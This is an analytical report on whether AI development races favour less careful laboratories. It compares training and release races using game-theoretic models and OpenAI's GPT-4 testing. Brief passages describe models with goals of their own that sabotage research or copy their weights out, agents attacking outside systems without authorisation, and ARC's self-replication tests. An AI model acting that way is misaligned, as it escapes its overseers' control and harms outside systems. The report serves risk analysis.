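# First to train or first to deploy: which AI race favours the least careful developer

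## What the argument says, and the stages at which an AI model can do harm

A small number of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, and they compete to reach each new level of capability first. Testing a model for dangerous abilities, securing it against thieves and finding out why it behaves as it does all take time, and a laboratory that skips such work can move sooner. Researchers who study the risks of AI have long worried that the laboratory that gets ahead will therefore tend to be one that takes fewer precautions, a claim called the selection argument.

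A laboratory can be "ahead" in either of two races. In the training race, laboratories compete to be the first to have a model of a given capability, whether or not anyone outside ever uses it. In the release race, they compete to be the first to offer such a model to people outside. Some precautions slow a laboratory in the release race but not in the training race, and even an unreleased model can do several kinds of serious harm.

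### The argument in steps

In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Precautions cost time.
2. Laboratories differ in how many precautions they take.
3. They are otherwise close enough together that the time saved can decide which of them gets there first.
4. Therefore the laboratory that gets there first tends to be one of the less careful.
5. Whether a catastrophe follows depends largely on how careful that laboratory is.
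6. Therefore competition makes a catastrophe more likely, where "catastrophe" means something on the scale of an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of human control over AI.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) state without qualification that developing AGI without regard for its safety is faster and easier than developing it safely. They write about the United States and China, but the reasoning also applies to companies. *To regulate or not* (2019) presents a mathematical model of an AI race in which a safe developer needs $W$ rounds of work to finish and an unsafe one needs only $W/s$, with $s$ greater than 1. If the safe developer needs 100 rounds and $s$ is 1.25, the unsafe developer finishes in 80. The model assumes this speed advantage, so it cannot be evidence that real precautions slow development this much.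 The outcome also depends on how close together the laboratories are, since a safe developer with a head start of more than 20 rounds would still win.

It is easier to accept that developers differ in care. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But a selection effect requires a difference in care among the few laboratories with enough computing power to lead, and the count is a poor guide to those.

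In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that care can also benefit a developer. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice and give that reason to the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. He grants that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. His evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and he has an interest in the conclusion. Still, if care attracts good researchers, a careful laboratory recovers some of the time that care takes.

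The claim that the least careful laboratory "gets there first" does not specify whether "there" means training a powerful model or releasing it. *To regulate or not* describes a single race whose winner leads in both the development and the deployment of powerful AI. Real laboratories train and release models at different times, and a different laboratory can be first at each stage. Suppose that one laboratory finishes training a model in January and tests it until July, while a rival finishes an equally capable model in April and releases it in May. The careful laboratory finishes training three months before its rival but releases its model two months after, so the claim is true only of release.

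The two races can also run at different speeds. In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is one of the competitors, replied that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Under that arrangement, companies would stop racing to release models but keep racing to train them.

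### Selecting for carelessness, or causing it

In the selection effect, the less careful laboratories win the race, but the race does not change how careful any laboratory is. People who worry about AI races are often thinking of an incentive effect instead, in which the race makes every laboratory less careful, whoever wins.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, describes the incentive effect in the release race. When one company reduces its safety testing to deploy sooner, the others come under pressure to match it. All of them end up spending less on safety than they would like, but their relative positions stay roughly the same, so the race does not select any of them.

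*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses an economic model to estimate how much racing could reduce laboratories' willingness to wait. In the model, laboratories trade speed against the hazard they impose on everyone. It starts from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A racing laboratory then accepts a month of delay only for a hazard cut of 8.3 percent a month, 33 times what a rule common to all laboratories would require. With a starting figure of 25 percent, the laboratory's threshold falls to 1.7 percent, still 6.9 times the common rule's. The common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe to 5.8 percent in the first case and 3.8 percent in the second. In both cases the race makes laboratories far less willing to wait, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the starting figure,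 which nobody knows.

Experimental evidence points the same way, but it shows carelessness as a result of falling behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which they could choose safe or unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and players who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. A trailing player who cuts corners may go on to win, so the result is compatible with races favouring careless developers, but midway through the race the careless players would be at the back. The players had far less at stake than a company does, which limits how far the finding generalises.

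A familiar argument for racing is that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead for this reason. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes the leading country will want to do this, and they see little sign of that in current American policy.

### Whether only the winner's care matters

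Under premise 5, the outcome depends on the laboratory that reaches very powerful AI first. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built their 2013 racing model on that assumption. It makes sense if the first very powerful AI either causes a catastrophe or gives its owner the means to prevent anyone else from causing one.

Without that assumption, any laboratory can cause the catastrophe, including one that arrives second or fifth. Rendall and colleagues invoke the "unilateralist's curse", by which the least cautious actor decides for everyone when several actors can each take a dangerous step alone and disagree about whether it is safe.

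*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) puts numbers on the difference. Its model has a leading and a following developer, either of which can bring about the catastrophe. If $\lambda_j(t)$ is developer $j$'s hazard at time $t$, the probability that $j$ causes the catastrophe by time $T$ is

$$I_j(T)=\int_0^T \lambda_j(t)\,e^{-\Lambda_A(t)-\Lambda_B(t)}\,dt,$$

where the exponential term is the chance that neither developer, $A$ or $B$, has caused one before $t$. Adding the two probabilities gives the total. With the follower left out, a ceiling on the leader's risk lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 65, and a lag on the model that the leader uses for its research lowers it to 68. With the follower racing, the same two measures raise the total from 80 percent to 97 and 87 respectively, under the model's assumption of "first-arrival closure". The follower pulls level with the restrained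 leader, and its own contribution climbs from 13 percent to 47 under the ceiling and 36 under the lag.

These figures follow from assumed hazards, and they are not evidence against restraint in general. A different rule in the same model, which sets aside 25 percent of computing power for safety work and 5 percent for research, lowers the total to 41 percent. The figures do show how much the argument depends on premise 5. Slowing a careful leader is dangerous if only the winner's care matters, because a less careful developer may win. But if every developer's care matters, a careful winner offers limited protection while a careless follower keeps going.

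### From pre-training to open weights

A model passes through several stages, and a precaution at each stage delays a different date. The stages overlap in practice, and laboratories often go back to an earlier one.

In the first stage, *pre-training*, the laboratory runs a huge amount of text and other data through the model, which learns by predicting what comes next. This produces a file of numbers called the weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. One precaution is to delay pre-training until security is good enough. In November 2026 Anthropic put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the delay was meant to improve protection against theft and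 make behaviour more reliable. Delaying pre-training also delays every later stage.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Capable models often find ways to score that their trainers did not intend, so a careful laboratory stops to inspect its graders and practice tasks before running them at scale. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes outside evaluators who would help assess training pipelines as well as finished models. Stopping to inspect delays the end of training, so the laboratory has its finished model later.

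*Evaluation* means testing that model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and its timing determines what it delays. In its January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, observed that the safety policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others centred on tests before public release. It asked for tests before widespread internal use at the latest. Those earlier tests delay internal use, whereas tests just before release delay only the release while staff go on using the model.

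*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines *internal deployment* as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Some systems never leave this stage. Meta, for example, used TestGen-LLM only inside the company, on its Instagram and Facebook platforms. As a precaution at this stage, also from November 2026, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that furthers upcoming models. The wait delays the model's use in research, and so perhaps the training of its successor, but does not change the date on which Anthropic first possesses the model.

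*Limited release* gives access to chosen outsiders, such as a few companies or security researchers. The laboratory can watch how they use the model before admitting anyone else, which delays general release. *General release* opens the model to the public, usually through a website or programming interface that the laboratory controls. Precautions at this stage include training the model to refuse harmful requests and filtering what users type, and this work delays the release. *Open weights* means publishing the model file itself, so that anyone can run or alter the model without the developer's permission. A careful developer would first have its own staff try to remove the safeguards, because some users certainly will. This testing delays publication of the weights but not the earlier stages.

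Only precautions taken before training ends, such as securing the computers and inspecting the reinforcement learning, can make a laboratory lose the training race for the model it is working on. Any precaution, early or late, can make it lose the release race, unless the laboratory does the work during a delay that would have happened anyway. Most of the familiar safety tests take place in the release gap, the time a model exists inside a laboratory before its release, so a laboratory that rushes them gains nothing in the training race for that model.

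### Which routes to catastrophe need a release

Most of the routes to catastrophe that researchers discuss do not require a model to be released. The training race would matter little in itself if unreleased models were harmless.

| Route | Needs a release? | Earliest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by the public | Yes | Limited release, for those with access |
| Theft of the weights | No | Pre-training, once there are weights worth stealing |
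| Misuse by insiders | No | As soon as staff can run the model |
| A model pursuing goals of its own | No | Possibly during training |
| AI speeding up AI research | No | Internal deployment |

METR argues that an AI model can cause harm before release if it is stolen, misused by insiders or has goals of its own. Cars are crash-tested and drugs go through clinical trials before sale because they mainly endanger the buyer. A powerful AI model endangers people who never use it, and can do so before it leaves the company. METR compares it to a dangerous pathogen, which a laboratory must contain from the day it starts work. Testing before release does little to stop a thief from taking the weights, and testing after internal use has begun can't prevent misuse that an employee has already committed. A model with unintended goals could sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company's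 machines, and in the summer of 2026 agents from several laboratories did attack outside systems without authorisation. METR still considers testing before release probably necessary, because it prevents many harms from outside users.

Models used internally may also have weaker safeguards. Stix and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, point out that a company has less commercial reason to make a model safe when its only users are staff rather than customers. Safeguards often reduce what a model can do, so the company also has a motive to leave them off internally. Its researchers may work with a "helpful-only" version, which complies with harmful requests that the public version would refuse. An internal model might also have permission to change the company's code or the training of its own successor. Stix and colleagues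 call much of this speculative, since companies publish little about their internal practice. If they are right, customers who punish obvious failures provide some check on the race to deploy but none on the race to train.

Unlike the other routes, AI speeding up AI research does no harm by itself. It shortens the time between one model and the next, which leaves less time to understand either. It also gives a laboratory a reason to withhold a model. Stix and colleagues argue that if a system can do its researchers' work, a company may earn more from using it than from selling it, and that withholding it denies rivals the benefit. Amodei writes in his September essay that AI's growing ability to build the next generation has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. His proposals for legislation follow from this. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar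 la IA de frontera*, companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as releases.

METR adds that training is much less reversible than public deployment or internal use. A company can stop misuse through its public service by taking the model off it, and can stop the danger from internal use by forbidding staff to use the model. But after a training run ends, the weights remain and someone may steal them. The comparison assumes that the company keeps the weights to itself on release. If it publishes them, it cannot recall the copies, so an open-weights release is at least as hard to undo as training. The company could delete a model it had never released, but that would not help if a thief already had it.

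### Step risk and state risk

Whether delay makes anyone safer depends on how a danger relates to time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* summarises the distinction. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition and does not in general depend on how long the move takes. Stephen McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the creation of the first superintelligent AI as a single large step.

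Laboratories build a series of models, so the terms need a slight adjustment. Step risk is the danger that comes once with each gain in capability, because nobody yet knows the properties of the stronger model. State risk is the danger that builds up for as long as a model of a given capability exists or is in use. As an invented example of state risk, if thieves have a 1 percent chance each month of stealing a model's weights, the chance that they succeed within a year is $1-0.99^{12}$, or about 11 percent, and within two years about 21 percent. As an invented example of step risk, if each of five successive models has a 2 percent chance of hiding disastrous goals, the chance that at least one does is $1-0.98^{5}$, or about 10 percent, whether the five appear over one year or over ten.

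Theft and misuse by the public are both mostly state risks, but the risk of theft begins with training and the risk of public misuse begins with release. A model with goals of its own is mainly a step risk, which the laboratory takes when it trains the model and first uses it. Holding back a finished model for six months therefore removes six months of public misuse, but the model can still be stolen during that time. Starting its training six months later delays all three risks.

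Postponing a step lowers the 2 percent in the example only if someone uses the time to learn how to build the next model better. Amodei's main defence of pacing, the practice of deliberately developing AI more slowly than a laboratory could, is that it gives researchers time to do this. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about how models might go wrong. He thinks they can learn much more from current models, and that an extra year or two of work on them before AI reaches the critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

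## The 2013 racing model, with one finish line and with two

Later mathematical work on AI races often refers back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper that models several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team can gain speed by dropping precautions. The race makes every team less careful, but the winner is at least as careful as its nearest rival, so the model does not reproduce the selection argument despite the similar setup.

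### How the model works

The race has five ingredients:

- There are $n$ teams. Each has a capability $c$, a random number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and $\mu$.
- Each team chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is $c-s$, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. The losers' precautions make no difference.
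- A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and $1-e$ if another team's AI works. The number $e$, called enmity, runs from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose one team has capability 0.8 and chooses safety 0.5, while another has capability 0.6 and chooses safety 0.2. Their scores are 0.3 and 0.4, so the weaker team wins by being less careful, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. This would happen often if teams chose their safety at random, but Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams choose in their own interest. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

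The size of $\mu$ determines how much carelessness can improve a team's chance of winning. A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping all its precautions. If capabilities run from 0 to 10, that will seldom change the result, but if they run from 0 to 0.1, the winner depends almost entirely on how many precautions each team takes.

### What the teams choose

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model three times, with different assumptions about what the teams know.

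In the first version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. "Racing to the Precipice" describes this as close to the situation of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Because all the teams have the same information, they choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$.

Now suppose that one team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $se$ more to it than losing, because an AI works with probability $s$ whoever builds it, and the team loses $e$ if that AI is a rival's. The benefit of cutting the corner is therefore $\varepsilon se/\mu$. The cost is that the team might have won anyway, with probability $1/n$, and its AI is now more dangerous by $\varepsilon$. In equilibrium the benefit and the cost are equal:

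$$\frac{\varepsilon s e}{\mu}=\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad s=\frac{\mu}{en}.$$

This holds when $\mu$ is less than $en$. When $\mu$ is larger, cutting corners gains a team too little to justify the danger, so every team chooses complete safety. With three teams, $e=1$ and $\mu=1$, each chooses a safety of 1/3, and the chance of disaster is 67 percent.

In the second version, each team knows its own capability $x$ but not the others'. Its equilibrium safety is

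$$s(x)=\frac{x}{en-e+1},$$

up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take fewer precautions than strong ones. A weak team seldom wins, so it seldom has to live with the extra danger, while cutting corners still improves its chances. With the same numbers as before, $s(x)=x/3$. The strongest of three teams has an average capability of 3/4, so its average safety is 1/4 and the chance of disaster is 75 percent.

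In the third version, every team knows every team's capability. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in capability between the leader and the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below $s-\Delta$. Winning that way is worth less than $s-\Delta$ to the runner-up, while staying behind is worth $(1-e)s$. The runner-up therefore has a reason to overtake only if $es$ is greater than $\Delta$, so the leader can raise its safety level as high as $\Delta/e$ without being overtaken. With three teams, the average $\Delta$ is 1/4, which again gives a 75 percent chance of disaster.

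| What the teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Average with $n=3$, $e=1$, $\mu=1$ | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | $\mu/(en)$ | 1/3 | 67% |
| Their own capability | $x/(en-e+1)$ | 1/4 | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | $\Delta/e$ | 1/4 | 75% |

These percentages follow from the chosen numbers and are not forecasts. If teams know nothing, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. With three teams and enmity of only 0.5, the chance falls to 33 percent when teams know nothing, 63 percent when each knows its own capability, and 53 percent when each knows everyone's.

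The 2013 paper's most surprising result is that the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) traces part of that result to an extreme assumption, that the slightest advantage in score wins the race for certain. It adds luck to the model, so that a team slightly behind still has a good chance of winning. Knowing everyone's capability then often makes the race safer than knowing only one's own, because teams that discover a wide gap compete less. It makes the race more dangerous only when small leads are close to decisive.

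### Less care all round, but no selection for carelessness

In this model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety because it would have nobody to outrun. The entire 67 or 75 percent chance of disaster therefore comes from the incentives that competition creates.

The race does not select for carelessness. When teams know nothing, they are all equally careful, so the most capable team wins. When each team knows its own capability, the most careful team wins. For example, three teams with capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 would choose safety levels of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, giving them scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The first team wins with three times the safety level of the last, but its AI still has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster.

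Something similar happens when everyone's capability is public. The leader stops at a safety level of $\Delta/e$ only if the runner-up would win were the leader any more careful, so the runner-up's safety must be lower than the leader's by $\Delta$. With $e=1$, the runner-up takes no precautions and still loses.

The 2013 model has no selection for carelessness because its teams all want the same things. They differ in care only because they differ in capability or luck, and a strong team has room to be more careful. The selection argument depends on laboratories differing in care for some other reason, such as their founders' beliefs, and the model includes no such differences.

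Armstrong and colleagues recommend changing the race by building trust between teams, sharing technology or merging projects. They also suggest directing research towards approaches in which taking risks gains a team little. Helping a more careful laboratory to win would be a good remedy if the problem were that the race favoured careless teams, but in the 2013 model the most careful team may already be winning.

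Competition does not always erode care in the model. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and $\mu$ is at least $en$, teams keep all their precautions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) therefore overstates the result when it summarises the argument as one in which competitive pressure inevitably forces players to erode safety standards.

In the model, building the AI and using it are a single event. When a team wins, its AI either works or causes a disaster. No time passes between finishing the AI and switching it on, so the team cannot test the finished AI first and nobody can steal it before it is used. The team has to take every precaution before the finish line, and each one slows the team down. A laboratory that rushes its training therefore looks the same in the model as one that trains carefully and rushes its release.

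### Changing the price of a precaution

In the 2013 model, each unit of safety always reduces speed by one unit. Real precautions vary in how much they slow a laboratory down. A laboratory can run some tests while its engineers prepare a product for launch, which adds hardly any delay, but securing a data centre before training starts may add months.

The calculation can allow for this if a unit of safety costs $k$ units of speed, so that a team's score becomes $c-ks$. This is new arithmetic on the model, not a result from the paper. Lowering safety by $\varepsilon$ now raises the chance of winning by $k\varepsilon/\mu$, and when teams know nobody's capability the equilibrium becomes

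$$s=\frac{\mu}{ken},$$

again with a maximum of 1. Halving the price of safety has the same effect as doubling the range of capabilities. With three teams, $e=1$ and $\mu=1$, the chances of disaster are as follows:

| Speed lost per unit of safety | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| $k=0.5$ | 33% | 50% | 53% |
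| $k=1/3$ | 0% | 25% | 40% |

The race is safer in all three versions when precautions slow teams down less, but this removes the danger entirely only when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. When everyone's capability is public, two teams will sometimes be nearly level, and the leader can then take almost no precautions without losing its lead, even if they slow it down only a third as much.

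In these terms, testing a finished model has $k=0$ in the training race for that model and usually a positive $k$ in the release race. Delaying pre-training has a positive $k$ in both races.

### Two finish lines

The next calculation, also new, gives the race two finish lines. Each team chooses a safety level $s_T$ for training and $s_R$ for the period between training and release. Each unit of safety at either stage reduces speed by $k$ units. The AI is harmless with probability $s_T s_R$, so neglect at either stage can cause a disaster. No team knows its own capability or any other team's, and everything else is as in the 2013 model.

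If the prize goes to the first laboratory to *train* the model, a laboratory cannot lose it by testing the model afterwards. It therefore takes full precautions in testing, $s_R=1$, and cuts corners only in training, where $s_T=\mu/(ken)$. If the prize goes to the first to *release* the model, both kinds of precaution slow a laboratory down, and repeating the earlier calculation gives $s_T=s_R=\mu/(ken)$.

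With three laboratories, $e=1$, $\mu=1$ and $k=0.5$, each precaution under competitive pressure falls to 2/3. The chance of disaster is then 33 percent if the prize goes to the first laboratory to train and 56 percent if it goes to the first to release. At $k=1$ the figures are 67 and 89 percent. Racing to release is more dangerous in this version because some precautions that don't affect a laboratory's chance of winning the training race reduce its chance of winning the release race.

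However, the comparison assumes that testing after training comes in time to prevent the disaster. If thieves could take the model, or the model could escape, as soon as it existed, only $s_T$ would protect anyone. Since $s_T$ is the same whether the prize is for training or for release, both races would have a 33 percent chance of disaster at $k=0.5$. So the release race is more dangerous than the training race only where a precaution taken after training could have prevented the harm.

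The equal size of the two prizes here also matters. If a laboratory cared much more about having the model than about selling it, it could face more pressure to cut its training precautions than its release tests.

### When the careless laboratory does win

Selection requires laboratories to differ in care before the race begins. In the simplest case there are two laboratories, one always careful and one always careless, whatever the other does. Each has a capability that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, as in the 2013 model, and care delays the careful laboratory by $d$ on the same scale. This calculation is also new to this report.

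The careful laboratory wins only if its capability exceeds the other's by more than $d$, which happens with probability $(1-d)^2/2$. The careless laboratory therefore wins with probability

$$1-\frac{(1-d)^2}{2}.$$

With no delay, each laboratory wins half the time. The careless laboratory wins 52 percent of races when $d=0.02$, 60 percent when $d=0.1$ and 76 percent when $d=0.3$.

The careless laboratory's chance depends on the delay divided by the spread between laboratories, meaning the range over which their finishing dates would vary if nobody took precautions. If that range is ten months, a delay of 0.02 is about six days, 0.1 is one month and 0.3 is three months. If the range is 30 months instead, a three-month delay is only 0.1, and the careless laboratory's chance falls from 76 percent back to 60.

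Both the delay and the spread can differ between the two races. Suppose the careful laboratory spends six days inspecting its training tasks and the rest of a three-month period testing the finished model, while its rival does neither. With a spread of ten months in both races, the careless laboratory is first to train 52 percent of the time and first to release 76 percent of the time. If the careful laboratory instead spent the whole three months securing its computers before pre-training, the careless one would win each race 76 percent of the time.

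The spread could also be narrower for release, for instance if laboratories rush out finished models when a rival announces one. With a spread of two months, a one-month delay gives the careless laboratory an 88 percent chance of releasing first.

Adding laboratories weakens the conclusion that a careless one will win. If one careless laboratory competes with $n-1$ careful ones, its chance is

$$\frac{1}{n}+d-\frac{d^n}{n}.$$

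With five laboratories, one of them careless, and $d=0.1$, the careless laboratory wins 30 percent of the time and each careful one 17.5 percent. The careless laboratory is the most likely single winner, but a careful one still wins 70 percent of the time. The selection argument is much stronger if several laboratories are careless, because any of them can then win.

Selection also can't raise the risk above that of the least careful laboratory, because it changes which laboratory is likely to win and not how careful each one is. An incentive effect can, because it can make every laboratory less careful. Suppose the careful laboratory's AI would cause a disaster 10 percent of the time and the careless one's 30 percent. If each is equally likely to win, the overall chance of disaster is 20 percent. A delay of 0.1 raises it to 22 percent and a delay of 0.3 to 25 percent, but no delay can raise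 it above 30 percent.

The formula treats care and capability as unrelated. If careful laboratories also tend to be more capable, as Amodei's account of recruiting implies, their advantage offsets some or all of the delay. If they tend to be less capable, their disadvantage adds to the delay.

### Whether later models separate the two races

In *To regulate or not*, The Anh Han and his co-authors model a race between teams with fixed habits, and carelessness does win there. Some teams always follow safety procedures, some never do, and others begin safely and then copy their opponent's last move. Two teams following the same procedures are equally fast, so an unsafe team always beats a safe one. In the formula above, the spread between laboratories is zero, so any delay decides the race. Teams also imitate strategies that earn more, so carelessness can spread through the whole population.

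Each unsafe team in the model has a probability $p_r$ of a personal setback that wipes out its earnings. When the final prize is large and close, all teams would be better off if everyone were safe as long as $p_r>1-1/s$, where $s$ is now the unsafe team's relative speed. But imitation favours safe behaviour only when $p_r>1-1/(3s)$. If cutting corners makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between these thresholds, teams drift towards unsafe development even though they would all be better off developing safely. The gap widens when more than two teams compete, because a larger group is more likely to contain an unsafe team, which then wins.

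*To regulate or not* comes fairly close to separating release from the final goal, because its teams sell intermediate products in every round before the final prize. When that prize is close, it matters more than sales, and unsafe teams do best unless the risk of a setback is high. When it is very far off, sales matter more and safe strategies generally take over, partly because a team caught behaving unsafely earns nothing from its product in that round. This suggests that a race for sales could reward carelessness less than a race for one very large prize, provided that customers find out who is careless. The separation is incomplete, though, because a single speed determines both sales and progress, and no team can finish a model and hold it back.

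*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested a version of this race on people, and winners tended to have chosen unsafe development more often than losers. The rules guarantee this result, so it is not evidence of selection. Both players made the same number of choices, and a safe choice moved a player forward one step while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half, so whoever was ahead at the end must have chosen the unsafe option more often. The experiment can show what tempts people to cut corners, but not whether cutting corners would decide a race between laboratories with different talent and resources.

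*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also examines the incentive effect. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

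Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but its effect on AGI's danger depends on the number of competitors. With only a few, extra resources can go toward safety as well as speed. Past a critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The researchers also find that a firm that credibly commits to moving slowly can lead its rivals to slow down. The race has one finish line, the achievement of AGI. The university's article refers to systems "developed or deployed unsafely" without distinguishing development from deployment.

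Several other models keep a single finish line. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) takes capability, safety and enmity from the 2013 paper and places the risk of disaster at the end of the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* bases its commercial prize on one arrival date for each laboratory. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two states compete to develop and deploy AGI in one contest. The size of the possible catastrophe does not delay deployment in this model, because the loss falls on both states whichever moves first and so cancels out of the decision about when to move.

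Emery and colleagues do not separate the dates either, but in their model losers can cause a disaster too, whereas in the 2013 model only the winner can. Overall safety is a weighted combination of the winner's precautions and the losers', and for plausible weights the race becomes more dangerous as the losers' share of the weight grows. Losers tend to be weaker teams that have cut more corners, and every team has a reason to rely on the others' precautions instead of taking its own.

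Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, separate knowing how to build a technology from using it. In their model, two states gain knowledge by chance, and in each period each state decides whether to "implement" the technology or wait until it understands the technology better. A state that trails an enemy by a modest margin may cut corners to win. When enmity is high, the overall danger can fall if the trailing state catches up.

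Making a technology safer can also backfire in this model. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states use the most powerful version they can at every stage if each use carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. At somewhat higher risks, the state that is behind can wait, and the overall danger drops. The same could happen with a release if better safeguards lead a laboratory to launch an AI model it would otherwise have held back. But in the racing model, implementing the technology covers designing, building and using it, and nothing can go wrong before a state implements it. The racing model therefore includes a decision about when to act, but no period in which a dangerous system exists unused.

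*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory that already has an AI model that would help both computer attackers and defenders. The laboratory chooses how long to let defenders use the model before releasing it to everyone. A longer head start protects more people, but the laboratory loses income from the delay. This setup isolates the release decision well, but it includes no training race to compare that decision with.

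*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) does separate the two dates. A firm's internal capabilities produce profit and risk only after a deployment lag, so unreleased models are harmless by assumption.

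## Shorter safety testing before release, from GPT-4 to o3

Mathematical models can be used to work out which precautions would slow a laboratory in each race, but not which ones real companies drop. Journalists and outside testers have documented several cases in which a company shortened or skipped a precaution. In nearly all of them, this let the company release its model earlier but not finish training it earlier. These cases fit the claim that most corner-cutting speeds up release. But companies train models in private and release them in public, so outsiders may just be more likely to learn about precautions dropped before release than about those dropped during training.

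### What OpenAI did in the months before GPT-4's release

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which describes the model's risks and the company's tests, reports that training finished in August 2022. The release gap was therefore between six and a half and seven and a half months.

During that time OpenAI tested the model and kept changing it. From August it recruited more than 50 outside experts, in fields including biological risk, cybersecurity and law, to provoke early versions into harmful behaviour, a practice called red teaming. It used their findings to retrain the model, then tested it again. People ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings and used it to grade answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI also used GPT-4 to check answers against written rules, and rewarded the model for refusing harmful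 requests and answering harmless ones. By OpenAI's own measurements, the released model complied with requests for forbidden content 82 percent less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

The version that OpenAI released can't have existed in August, because some of the retraining used answers that ChatGPT's users had flagged as false, and OpenAI did not open ChatGPT to the public until 30 November 2022. That version was therefore at most 15 weeks old when it was released. OpenAI's staff ran adversarial tests on it on 10 March, four days before release, although they had tested similar versions earlier. In August, OpenAI most likely had the pre-trained model, which had much of GPT-4's ability but was not yet fit to sell.

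Some outside tests were still incomplete at release. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire money and other resources. It found the versions it tested ineffective at these tasks. But ARC never had the final version, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts, and it could not train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require both the final version and further training.

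OpenAI says it spent six months on safety work for GPT-4. If it had skipped all of that work, it might have released the model in mid-September 2022, but it would not have had the pre-trained model any sooner than August. Even six months probably overstates the delay caused by safety work, because the same retraining made the model more useful, and a company that rushed out the August model would have released a worse product. In OpenAI's comparison, people preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's 70 percent of the time.

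OpenAI also waited partly because it worried about racing. It hired forecasters to predict how the launch would affect the pace of AI development, and they expected that waiting another six months would reduce the acceleration. The company released the model in March anyway.

### "Less than a week" against "six months"

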